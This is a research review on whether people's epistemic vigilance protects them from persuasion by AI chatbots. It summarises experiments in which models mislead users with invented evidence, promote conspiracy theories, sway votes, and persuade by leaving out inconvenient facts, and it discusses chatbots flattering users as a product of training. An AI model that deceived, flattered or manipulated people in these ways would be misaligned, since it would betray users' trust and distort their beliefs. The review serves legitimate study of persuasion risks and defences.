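Vigilance theorists can also point out that people who believe by default are not gullible if they stop believing when they have reason to. Levine can agree and still think people are vulnerable. Believing by default works well because most speakers are honest, but dishonest speakers, such as fraudsters, can exploit it as long as they give no cause for suspicion. *Automated Trust* (Levine, 2026) applies the theory to AI, describing students who used references that an AI had made up. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two. The students presumably skipped this because nothing about the references seemed wrong, as his theory predicts, though some may not have cared.

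### What makes people suspicious

Sperber and colleagues ask how people could recognise a reason for suspicion if they weren't already vigilant. Levine's theory seems to need some kind of monitoring, since a trigger has no effect unless the listener notices it. Sperber and colleagues suggest that two processes may run side by side, one working out what a message means on the assumption that it is reliable and the other assessing whether it is. This is close to a truth-default with ongoing monitoring.

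The two sides therefore disagree less about whether people have defences than about how often deception triggers them. Levine's trusting listeners would be about as safe as Mercier's cautious ones if nearly every harmful lie came with a sign that listeners noticed. On either account, listeners would be vulnerable to a persuader that gave no such sign, except where its claims conflicted with what they already believed.

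According to Levine, people become suspicious when a speaker has an obvious motive to lie, when a message contradicts itself or known facts, when someone else warns them, or when the speaker behaves oddly. All of these could happen with an AI, but some are much less likely than with a person.

A chatbot rarely seems to have a motive to lie, though users may suspect its developer of one. But many false statements by AI have no motive behind them, so a listener who looks only for a motive will miss them. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes strategic deception, which a system produces selectively when rewards or instructions favour it, from hallucination, in which a model produces falsehoods without any such incentive.

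Inconsistency is a more promising trigger. Chatbots do sometimes contradict themselves or say something the user knows to be wrong, and Richter's experiments suggest that people notice a conflict with firm knowledge almost at once. Inconsistency helps less on unfamiliar subjects. Chatbots also don't face the strain of lying, which can cause a human to make mistakes. Jones and Bergen add that a language model might keep arguing for a weak position long after social pressure would have made a person back down.

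Warnings from other people may matter most, because they can work even when a chatbot's answers show no sign of being unreliable. Users can learn from news reports, friends and teachers that chatbots make things up. But a general warning applies equally to true and false answers, so it makes people more willing to reject claims without helping them tell which ones are false. A warning that a chatbot often invents references is more useful, because people then know what to look up.

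Odd behaviour is the trigger for suspicion that machines are least likely to set off. A written answer has no shaky voice or nervous glance, and a model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. These cues were never much use for detecting lies, so losing them makes little difference to people's accuracy. But they did sometimes make people stop and think, even if for the wrong reasons.

### Whether people can spot AI text and AI deception

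A message can also arouse suspicion if it seems to come from a machine pretending to be a person, but most people are bad at telling when a machine wrote it. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions such as dating profiles and job applications. The participants did little better than chance. They tended to treat contractions, first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, and a model can easily include all of these.

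People can mistake an AI for a human even when they are trying to spot the AI. In 2025 Jones and Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time, then decide which was which. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of person, participants chose it as the human 73% of the time. They knew one of the two was an AI, so lack of suspicion can't explain the result.

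Experience can make people much better at recognising AI writing. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer (2025) showed 300 articles, half of them written by AI, to five people who often used AI for writing. The majority opinion of the five was wrong about only one article. They noticed words that models often use, as well as formulaic structure and a lack of originality. Newer models' writing may lack some of these signs, so this skill probably needs regular practice.

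However, recognising AI text is different from recognising a false claim. A chatbot's users already know that a machine is answering them, and most of its answers may be true. Knowing that it is a machine may not make them more careful, since people in Tomaino's experiments argued back less when they thought they were talking to an AI.

Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2024) studied deception by an AI that people knew was an AI. They asked 1,192 people to judge whether statements such as news headlines were true, with help from an AI that sometimes misled them. False verdicts were more convincing when the AI gave reasons for them, and its deceptive explanations persuaded people more than its honest ones did. Neither a habit of careful thinking nor distrust of AI reliably protected people. Participants did find explanations less credible when the reasons didn't support the conclusion, as the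 theory of epistemic vigilance would predict, but this gave them little protection against valid arguments based on invented facts.

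## The view that AI removes the cues vigilance relies on

Danry's participants knew that an AI was advising them, and it misled them anyway. One explanation is that people check what a machine tells them, but look for cues that are informative only when they come from a person. If so, we can accept nearly all of Mercier's evidence about human persuaders and still expect people to be vulnerable to AI.

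### The Cognitive Trojan Horse

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, develops this explanation into a hypothesis. He agrees that human defences work and that most propaganda and advertising has failed. In his account, people look for reasons to doubt a message and provisionally accept it if they find none. They learn much of what to look for from their experience of other people. Someone who explains a complicated subject without hesitating has usually thought about it. Someone who listens closely to a stranger's problem is giving up time and attention, which suggests goodwill. An adviser who gains nothing from the advice has little reason to mislead.

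Companies train chatbots to give answers that people find useful, and people like fluent, attentive and friendly answers, so training produces these traits. A language model writes just as smoothly when it invents a fact as when it reports one. It can respond to every detail of a user's situation with almost no effort, and it has no financial stake in whether the user believes it. Maynard calls such traits "honest non-signals". They are honest because the model really is fluent and helpful, but they don't indicate the knowledge or goodwill they would indicate in a person. On this view, people can lower their guard even though nobody has deceived them.

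People are used to ignoring signals that anyone can fake, such as a company's boast that its product is the best. Maynard thinks they don't treat a chatbot's answers this way, because the answers look as if they took expertise to write and nobody seems to be selling anything. The answers also address the user's own question, which an advertisement can't do.

A small calculation shows how a trait can stop being a signal. Suppose people explain themselves fluently 80% of the time when they are right and 40% of the time when they are wrong. If a listener thinks a speaker is as likely to be right as wrong, a fluent explanation should raise the listener's confidence to

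(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 67%.

A chatbot that is equally fluent whether it is right or wrong provides no such evidence, so the listener's confidence should stay at 50%. Listeners who respond to its fluency as they would to a person's will be too confident, by an amount that depends on how often the chatbot is right:

| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Listener's confidence after a fluent answer |
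|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

The mistake does little harm on questions the chatbot nearly always gets right. Maynard worries about accurate chatbots too, because people who stop evaluating good answers may carry the habit to subjects where the answers are worse.

People can also rely on a chatbot to judge whether an argument is sound or whether to trust a newspaper, which leaves the chatbot to do the checking that would otherwise protect them from it. Training also rewards answers that people prefer, so chatbots learn to agree with their users. A human flatterer usually wants something, which people can watch for, but a chatbot may agree with them without any plan for them to notice.

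Maynard allows that this vulnerability may not last. Much of vigilance is learned, and he points out that people learned to be sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. He also expects the effect to be weaker after a warning, in important decisions, and among people who know the subject or compare several sources. Users who notice a chatbot's repeated mistakes should also become more careful.

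### Scale and skill

McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, thinks the main reason to worry about persuasive AI is that it can talk to so many people that it can change many minds even if it rarely gets past their defences. McKenna expects AI to be about as persuasive as people, partly because vigilance may limit how far anyone can be persuaded. But suppose a skilled canvasser talks to 2,000 people during a campaign and persuades one in 20, or 100 people. A chatbot that persuades only one in 200 would change 50,000 minds if ten million people talked to it.

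McKenna also worries about who controls the supply of arguments. Most disputed questions have good arguments on several sides, and people depend on each other to hear them all. Whoever runs a powerful AI system could produce vast numbers of arguments for one side, and few organisations have the money and technology to do this. McKenna compares such a system to a sophist, who will argue for any conclusion on request without believing it.

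Vigilance gives little protection against this, because people can only evaluate the arguments they encounter. A reader might judge ten arguments correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because nobody presented the ten on the other side. However, producing an argument doesn't ensure that people will encounter it, and rival persuaders can use AI too. The danger is therefore greatest where one company or government controls the systems that most people use.

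Others expect AI to become more persuasive than any human. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) compares AI with ordinary people, typical professionals such as salespeople, and the best persuaders in each field, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussions. Linch places the AI systems of mid-2026 between the professionals and the best persuaders in short laboratory conversations, but only between ordinary people and professionals in the real world. The real-world estimate is lower partly because people in jobs that depend on persuasion don't seem to have taken up AI any faster than other office workers. Linch thinks AI could soon do much better than the best humans, and that it wouldn't need anything like hypnosis.

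McKenna and Linch disagree about whether persuasion is limited mainly by the listener or by the speaker. If the listener is the main limit, even a far more skilled speaker will be only slightly more persuasive. The long record of failed persuasion can't settle this, because until recently all persuaders were human, and their audiences could look for the usual signs of ignorance or self-interest. People might resist less if those signs were missing, which experiments could test by changing one cue at a time.

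### Knowing that the speaker is a machine

The simplest cue to test is whether people think they are talking to a machine. In three sets of experiments, a language model wrote the replies, and the researchers varied what they told participants about who was writing.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025), Boissin, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o talk with 955 participants and argue against a belief each of them held, either a conspiracy theory or another claim that experts would reject. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, while others read that they were talking to an "expert". On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. The label made no detectable difference, and neither did giving the replies a more human tone. In the "expert" group, 21% suspected an AI,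 but excluding them did not change the result. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts and evidence persuaded participants.

Tomaino's participants argued less and changed their minds more when their partner was labeled as an AI. They were discussing matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and many thought an AI's position was hard-coded.

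Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, expected a chatbot to be more persuasive when labelled as an AI, but found the reverse. Their 554 American and British participants had negative views of the Covid-19 vaccine, and each described a conspiracy theory they believed. Claude then argued against the theory, except in a control group, which discussed the fire service. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and by 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person. The researchers had removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and they acknowledge that this may have left the most gullible people in that group.

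| | Subject | Supposed human partner | More persuasive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomaino | Matters of opinion | Another participant | AI |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other doubtful beliefs | An "expert" | No difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Covid-19 conspiracy theories | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | Human |

The studies may disagree partly because they covered different subjects. Few facts bear on when to exercise, so listeners' main defence is their own objections, and people who don't bother to object lose it. Objections may matter less when there is plenty of evidence against a belief. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to the source when the subject is their own health, and that people may have grown warier of AI since the earlier study. However, their participants reported about as much silent disagreement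 with an AI as with a supposed human, so Tomaino's explanation may not apply outside matters of opinion.

These results are hard to use for or against Maynard. Boissin and colleagues found that the label made no difference, which could be because people apply human standards to machines without adjusting them, or because they ignore the source and judge the evidence. The Covid-19 experiment is harder to reconcile with his view, because people discounted the machine's arguments without anyone telling them to.

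### Conversational style

Conversational style is closer to the traits Maynard has in mind. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, who told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. Some answers were more conversational than others. Participants found the information more credible when the style was more conversational, even when the information was absurd.

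A friendly manner is no evidence that ginger treats cancer, so these participants responded to a non-signal much as Maynard describes. But Liao and Sundar didn't compare the chatbot with a person, and a friendly human adviser might have gained just as much credibility. They also used only false information, so we can't tell whether the conversational style made people worse at telling true answers from false ones or just readier to believe any answer.

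A human tone made no difference in the study by Boissin and colleagues, but those participants already held a firm belief and then debated it. Liao and Sundar's participants read a single answer on a subject they may have known little about. Style may matter most when people have little else to judge an answer by, as is often the case when they ask a chatbot for information.

Liao and Sundar also tested ways to make people more careful. A small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce their trust. A button for checking whether evidence supported the answer reduced trust only among people who clicked it. Nearly half of those offered the button clicked it. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the button may not have caused the whole difference.

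### Apparent neutrality

A chatbot's apparent lack of self-interest might attract people who distrust other people's motives. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* reports a study in which 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia imagined 30 situations and chose whom to consult in each. Overall, they chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI such as ChatGPT 28% of the time. Students with less trust in adults, peers and priests tended to choose AI more often.

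This is weak evidence that people turn to AI because it seems neutral. The sample was small, the situations were imaginary, and the students mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented. They may have preferred ChatGPT to a priest for such questions because they thought it was more likely to know the answer, not because they suspected the priest of bias.

Tormala and Lu provide more direct support for this view (reported in Stanford University, 2025). They found that people were more receptive to a message opposing their views when they thought an AI had produced it. Participants considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be.

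In the Covid-19 experiment, Ballot and colleagues again found the opposite. Participants considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human, though the same model had written both sets of replies. This difference in perceived neutrality statistically accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points by which the human label was more persuasive. However, participants rated neutrality only after the conversation, so some may have thought their partner neutral because the arguments had convinced them.

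People seem to be more easily persuaded by a speaker they consider neutral, but they don't always consider a machine neutral. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT change your mind?* describes a study that found little evidence that an AI's identity made its messages persuasive. The researchers add that if AI did influence people by seeming objective, it could lose that influence as public attitudes changed.

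### A visible motive

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political question with a model instructed to change their minds. Before the conversation, some of them read a warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

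The warning reduced the change in participants' attitudes by about 48%, or roughly two points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would take, but this made no detectable difference. The warning did not significantly reduce participants' trust in AI in general, so they may have become suspicious only of that conversation.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested whether ChatGPT is less persuasive when people suspect it of a partisan motive. Their 2,144 American participants talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had instructions to argue for the view held by most academic economists, without making anything up. Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying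 that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of the message also discussed Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT. Republicans read about his donation to Joe Biden's re-election campaign, and Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in the model's influence. Among participants who had held the belief strongly, the strongest warning reduced the share who abandoned it completely from 34% to 22%.

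In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, another group read only that AI systems may be biased and that users shouldn't treat them as a final authority. This warning had almost no effect. Knowing that a chatbot is fallible therefore seems to protect people less than suspecting that it favours the other side or that somebody is using it to influence them. Orchinik and Rand's general warning also named no side, but it raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. The two studies used different topics and models, so researchers would need to test both kinds of warning in one experiment to be sure.

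Levine's theory predicts this pattern, because an obvious motive is one of the things that stop people from presuming honesty. The transcripts also suggest that the warning worked by prompting people to argue. Those who had read the strongest version showed little sign of simply dismissing what the model wrote. They wrote more and argued more, which Tomaino's participants did less when they thought they were talking to an AI. Suspicion may give people a reason to argue with a machine even if they don't expect to persuade it.

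Yet the warnings left much of the persuasion in place, about half in one study and nearly three-quarters in the other. Noticing bias without a warning may help even less. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues had people make political decisions while talking to a model with a liberal bias, a conservative bias or neither. For example, Republicans who used the liberal model moved money from public safety to education and welfare. According to PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI*, about half of the people who used a biased model recognised its bias, but noticing it was not enough to counter the effect. Those who noticed may have seen a slant without suspecting that anyone meant to persuade them.

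### Suspicion and good judgement

The warning experiments support part of Maynard's hypothesis, because people resisted less when they had no reason to suspect an ulterior motive. But his comparison of AI to a new pathogen that the immune system has no template for recognising seems too strong, since a few sentences about what somebody might be using the AI for were enough to make people more resistant. In ordinary use, people may lack that information more than the ability to respond to it.

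More resistance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a model to defend the view of most economists, so the participants who resisted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs. In signal detection terms, the warning changed their criterion for accepting claims, and nothing in the results suggests that it improved their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell true claims from false ones. A politician could similarly turn supporters against an accurate chatbot by accusing it of favouring the other party. Orchinik and Rand want future research to look for warnings that make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. Their own experiments couldn't measure discernment well, because most of the political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides.

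Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable because they use AI more, may be too confident of catching its mistakes, and are better at finding reasons for whatever they have come to believe. The evidence is slight and mixed. People who enjoy effortful thinking, one kind of sophistication he has in mind, appear to be easier for language models to persuade. But PsyPost reports that in the experiments with biased models, people who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected.

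Researchers have yet to test the hypothesis's central claim directly. They could present true and false statements from a person and from a chatbot, vary how fluent or friendly each one is, and see whether the same trait misleads people more when it comes from the chatbot. Maynard suggests adding hesitation and expressions of doubt to a chatbot's answers to see whether people believe them less readily. Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, have designed an experiment on a related question. Their 180 participants first judge whether general-knowledge statements are true, then see a person and an AI disagree about them. Some participants learn that the AI is more accurate, some that the person is, and others learn nothing about accuracy. If people hold both to the same standard, they should give a reputation for accuracy equal weight in either case.

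## Whether conversation persuades where broadcasting does not

Much of the evidence that mass persuasion fails comes from advertisements and broadcasts, which give everyone the same message and can't reply. A voter who thinks an advertisement ignores the cost of a policy can't ask about it, so the objection stands. In a conversation, the persuader can learn of the objection and answer it. The voter can also ask for evidence, and has to read each reply before writing the next message, which helps hold their attention. Even Mercier's account therefore gives some reason to expect conversation to persuade better than broadcasting.

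But conversation doesn't always persuade people. Working America's canvassers spoke to people on their doorsteps and still had almost no effect on how those people voted in general elections.

### Deep canvassing

Deep canvassing has worked better. Canvassers ask people about their own experiences, listen without judging them and tell a story in return. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) tested the method on 501 voters in Miami. Conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

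In 2020 Kalla and Broockman reported three more field experiments, with 6,869 voters. When canvassers used only arguments about immigration, they had no detectable effect. When they also exchanged personal stories with voters, attitudes shifted by about 0.08 SD, and the change lasted at least four months. Good listening may not be the reason, because Broockman, Kalla and two colleagues later found that it did not make video conversations more persuasive.

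### Experiments with AI

Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024) tested whether AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories, which looked very hard to do. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of messages. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. Someone writing a leaflet has to guess which evidence readers find convincing, but these participants had told the model. However, the control group talked to the model about something else, so the experiment didn't measure how much a written rebuttal would have reduced belief.

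Hackenburg and colleagues made that comparison in 2025, in experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message, a somewhat larger advantage than GPT-4o's. But the 200-word message took about a minute to read, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so some of the difference may come from the extra time and content rather than the exchange itself. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which conversations with AI persuaded people no better than a single basic argument. Conversation's advantage over a good written argument is therefore less certain than its advantage over an advertisement.

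Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could change how people feel about candidates in real elections. About two months before the 2024 American presidential election, they had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a scale from 0 to 100, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Models were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

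Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, directly compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### AI against human persuaders

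A skilled person might persuade as well as a machine if given the same time to talk. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* pooled eight early studies with 20,184 participants and found an average difference in persuasiveness between language models and people of 0.01 SD, which could easily be due to chance. But many human persuaders in such studies had little reason to try hard.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave human persuaders much stronger incentives and more time to prepare. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, British adults rated their agreement with a policy, exchanged written messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control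 group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters chose the policies they expected to argue best and knew them three weeks in advance. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

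| Human persuaders | Number | Effect on listeners | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Best tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none exceeded the AI's average. Among listeners who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

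These results apply to text conversations between strangers. A debater might do better face to face, and a friend or family doctor has a relationship with the listener that the AI lacked. The chat software also put human debaters at a disadvantage. It stopped them from pasting in prepared text, which kept out AI-written messages but meant they had to type out everything they had researched. They also couldn't start typing until the listener had replied.

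### Throughput

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested whether the AI's advantage came from throughput, meaning how much text it could deliver in a given time.

The researchers first tried to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they weren't detectably more persuasive. The AI still led them by 4.1 percentage points.

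The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length, making it wait about 92 seconds before each reply and write about 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points. The limited AI kept people talking for about as many turns as the unlimited one, so longer conversations can't explain the difference between them.

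The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at its full speed and length, and about 12 when limited. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness. Limiting the AI also lowered listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they learned by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of how well it understood them.

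The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase in the debaters' claims implies that they made only four or five per conversation after coaching, yet they persuaded people as well as an AI that made 12. The experiment also changed the AI's speed and message length together, so it can't separate their effects.

Even if the number of claims matters, it could affect persuasion in several ways. Each claim might add a little to the case. More claims might also make it more likely that one addresses the listener's real concern. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without judging its contents, which would be a failure of vigilance. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

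The 2025 experiments also suggest that information persuades people. Hackenburg and colleagues told models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models given instructions based on deep canvassing did worse than those given the basic instruction, though deep canvassing had worked for human canvassers where arguments had failed. One possible reason is that canvassers can share something that happened to a real person, and a model has no such experience to share. The topics also differed, and facts may do more to change opinions about a tax than feelings about a group of people.

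Models that had information about the listener in advance were only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age and party. On average, this personalisation added 0.43 percentage points, and no method added more than one point. But even a model that starts with no information can respond to what the person writes, so this result leaves open how much more persuasive a model becomes by answering people's objections.

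Training had a larger effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then had the chatbot send that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, matching one version of the far larger GPT-4o. Persuaders therefore may not need the most advanced systems.

### Why persuasive messages are hard to find

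Being able to search quickly through many facts is a bigger advantage if the right ones are hard to find. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, gives a mathematical reason to think they are. A persuader knows a set of true facts and chooses which to report, and the listener updates their beliefs by the rules of probability. The persuader's problem is whether any selection of facts R would raise the listener's confidence in a claim E to some threshold p:

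P(E | R) ≥ p.

Suppose someone has stolen money from a company, and eight employees are equally likely to be the thief. Three work in accounts and five work elsewhere. A persuader wants the manager to believe that the thief works in accounts. Fact A clears two people from other departments, fact B clears two more, and fact C clears two of the people in accounts.

| Facts reported | Suspects left | Chance that the thief works in accounts |
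|---|---|---|
| None | 3 accountants, 5 others | 38% |
| A, B and C | 1 accountant, 1 other | 50% |
| A and B | 3 accountants, 1 other | 75% |

The persuader says nothing false, but leaving out fact C makes the manager much more confident than the full evidence justifies. Three facts allow only eight possible selections, but 40 allow more than a trillion. The value of each fact can depend on which others the persuader reports, so there may be no shortcut to finding a good selection, although checking one that somebody else has found takes a single calculation.

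Wojtowicz argues that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. In *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, Grastien (2025) found and corrected an error in the proof. Grastien also showed that the problem is easy if the persuader must make the listener completely certain, because reporting every fact will then work if anything will.

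This difference between finding and checking helps explain why people accept arguments they could have assembled themselves from public information, and suggests why persuasion has needed so much skilled labour. But the theorem is about the hardest cases, and Wojtowicz notes that picking out examples that support a conclusion is often easy. The hardest cases are hard for machines too, though a machine can search faster than a debater with 95 seconds to reply.

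The manager in this example accepts each fact without asking why the persuader chose it. A more vigilant manager would ask whether anyone had investigated the accountants. Warning people that somebody may be using a chatbot to persuade them could help by prompting such questions.

### Is vigilance working or failing?

Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, sees the 2025 experiments as good news about human reason, because the models persuaded people by giving them evidence, and psychological tricks added little. Stafford points out that people have been able to put lies in books for thousands of years, and expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable. On this reading, Mercier was right about how people evaluate messages, and AI persuades them because it can give them more reasons than an advertisement can.

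This reading is less reassuring if the evidence is false. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations in these conditions contained about 22 factual claims, of which 30%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, Lin and colleagues found that models made more false statements when they argued for right-wing candidates.

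Newer models may be able to persuade without sacrificing accuracy. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), one persuasive chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments, and 95.7% of its claims were accurate. That accuracy came from the model, not from listeners' resistance to false claims.

Listeners seem to put up little such resistance during a conversation. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers were almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (correlation 0.05). Inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion as accurate ones and were just as likely to leave people feeling that they had learned a lot.

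*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether truth gives a persuader an advantage. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model argued either for or against it. Another AI fact-checked the theories and rated about nine in ten false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

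| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When models were free to lie, truth had no consistent advantage. Participants also thought GPT-4o gave stronger arguments and more new information when it argued for the conspiracy than when it argued against it. One participant's confidence that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

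All of these people started out unsure, so they had few firm beliefs to check the model's claims against. The experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot could convince someone who firmly rejects a theory. In the first experiment, large changes were also more common toward the truth than away from it. Of those who heard the case against their theory, 16% moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

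Participants were also more careful about what they would tell others. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguing against the theories reduced the share of participants who would post in favour of them by 24 percentage points. Arguing for them had much less effect on posts, even when it had changed beliefs just as much. People may demand better evidence when their reputation is at stake, which would help stop false beliefs from spreading.

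### Accuracy instructions and corrections

When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. About 15% of the time, the model failed to argue for the conspiracy at all, often arguing against it as it presented the facts.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without this instruction. It usually argued against the conspiracy even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three companies' models mostly promoted it when told to. Safeguards can therefore work, but people can't assume their model has them.

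AI arguments for conspiracies don't seem to depend on outright lies to work. When GPT-4o tried to promote a conspiracy using only accurate claims, it still had 64% of its usual effect. It could do this as the persuader in the theft example did, by reporting suggestive facts and omitting the ones that explained them. Claude was also at least as good at promoting conspiracies as Gemini, though about 41% of its claims were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

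Costello and colleagues told participants afterwards that the model had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19 points, to below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% confident about the aircraft ended up 10% confident.

This is encouraging, but outside an experiment there may be no one to tell people that a chatbot has misled them. To find out whether the correction worked because it was true or because it came last, researchers would have to let a model promote the conspiracy again afterward.

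### What listeners can check

Listeners can usually judge whether a conclusion follows more easily than they can check the facts behind it, and an AI makes this difference much larger because it can present so many claims so quickly. If each check takes two minutes, checking 37 claims would take 74 minutes, about five times as long as the conversation.

People don't have to check everything, however. Suppose a listener picks five claims at random and looks them up. If 30% of the model's claims are false, the chance of catching at least one is

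1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

If only 4.3% are false, as with the more accurate chatbot, the chance falls to about 20%. Spot checks therefore work well against a persuader that lies often, much less well against one that lies occasionally, and not at all against one that only leaves things out.

People can also learn from a persuader's record. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders also earned money when they succeeded.

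| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Followed advice towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed advice towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |

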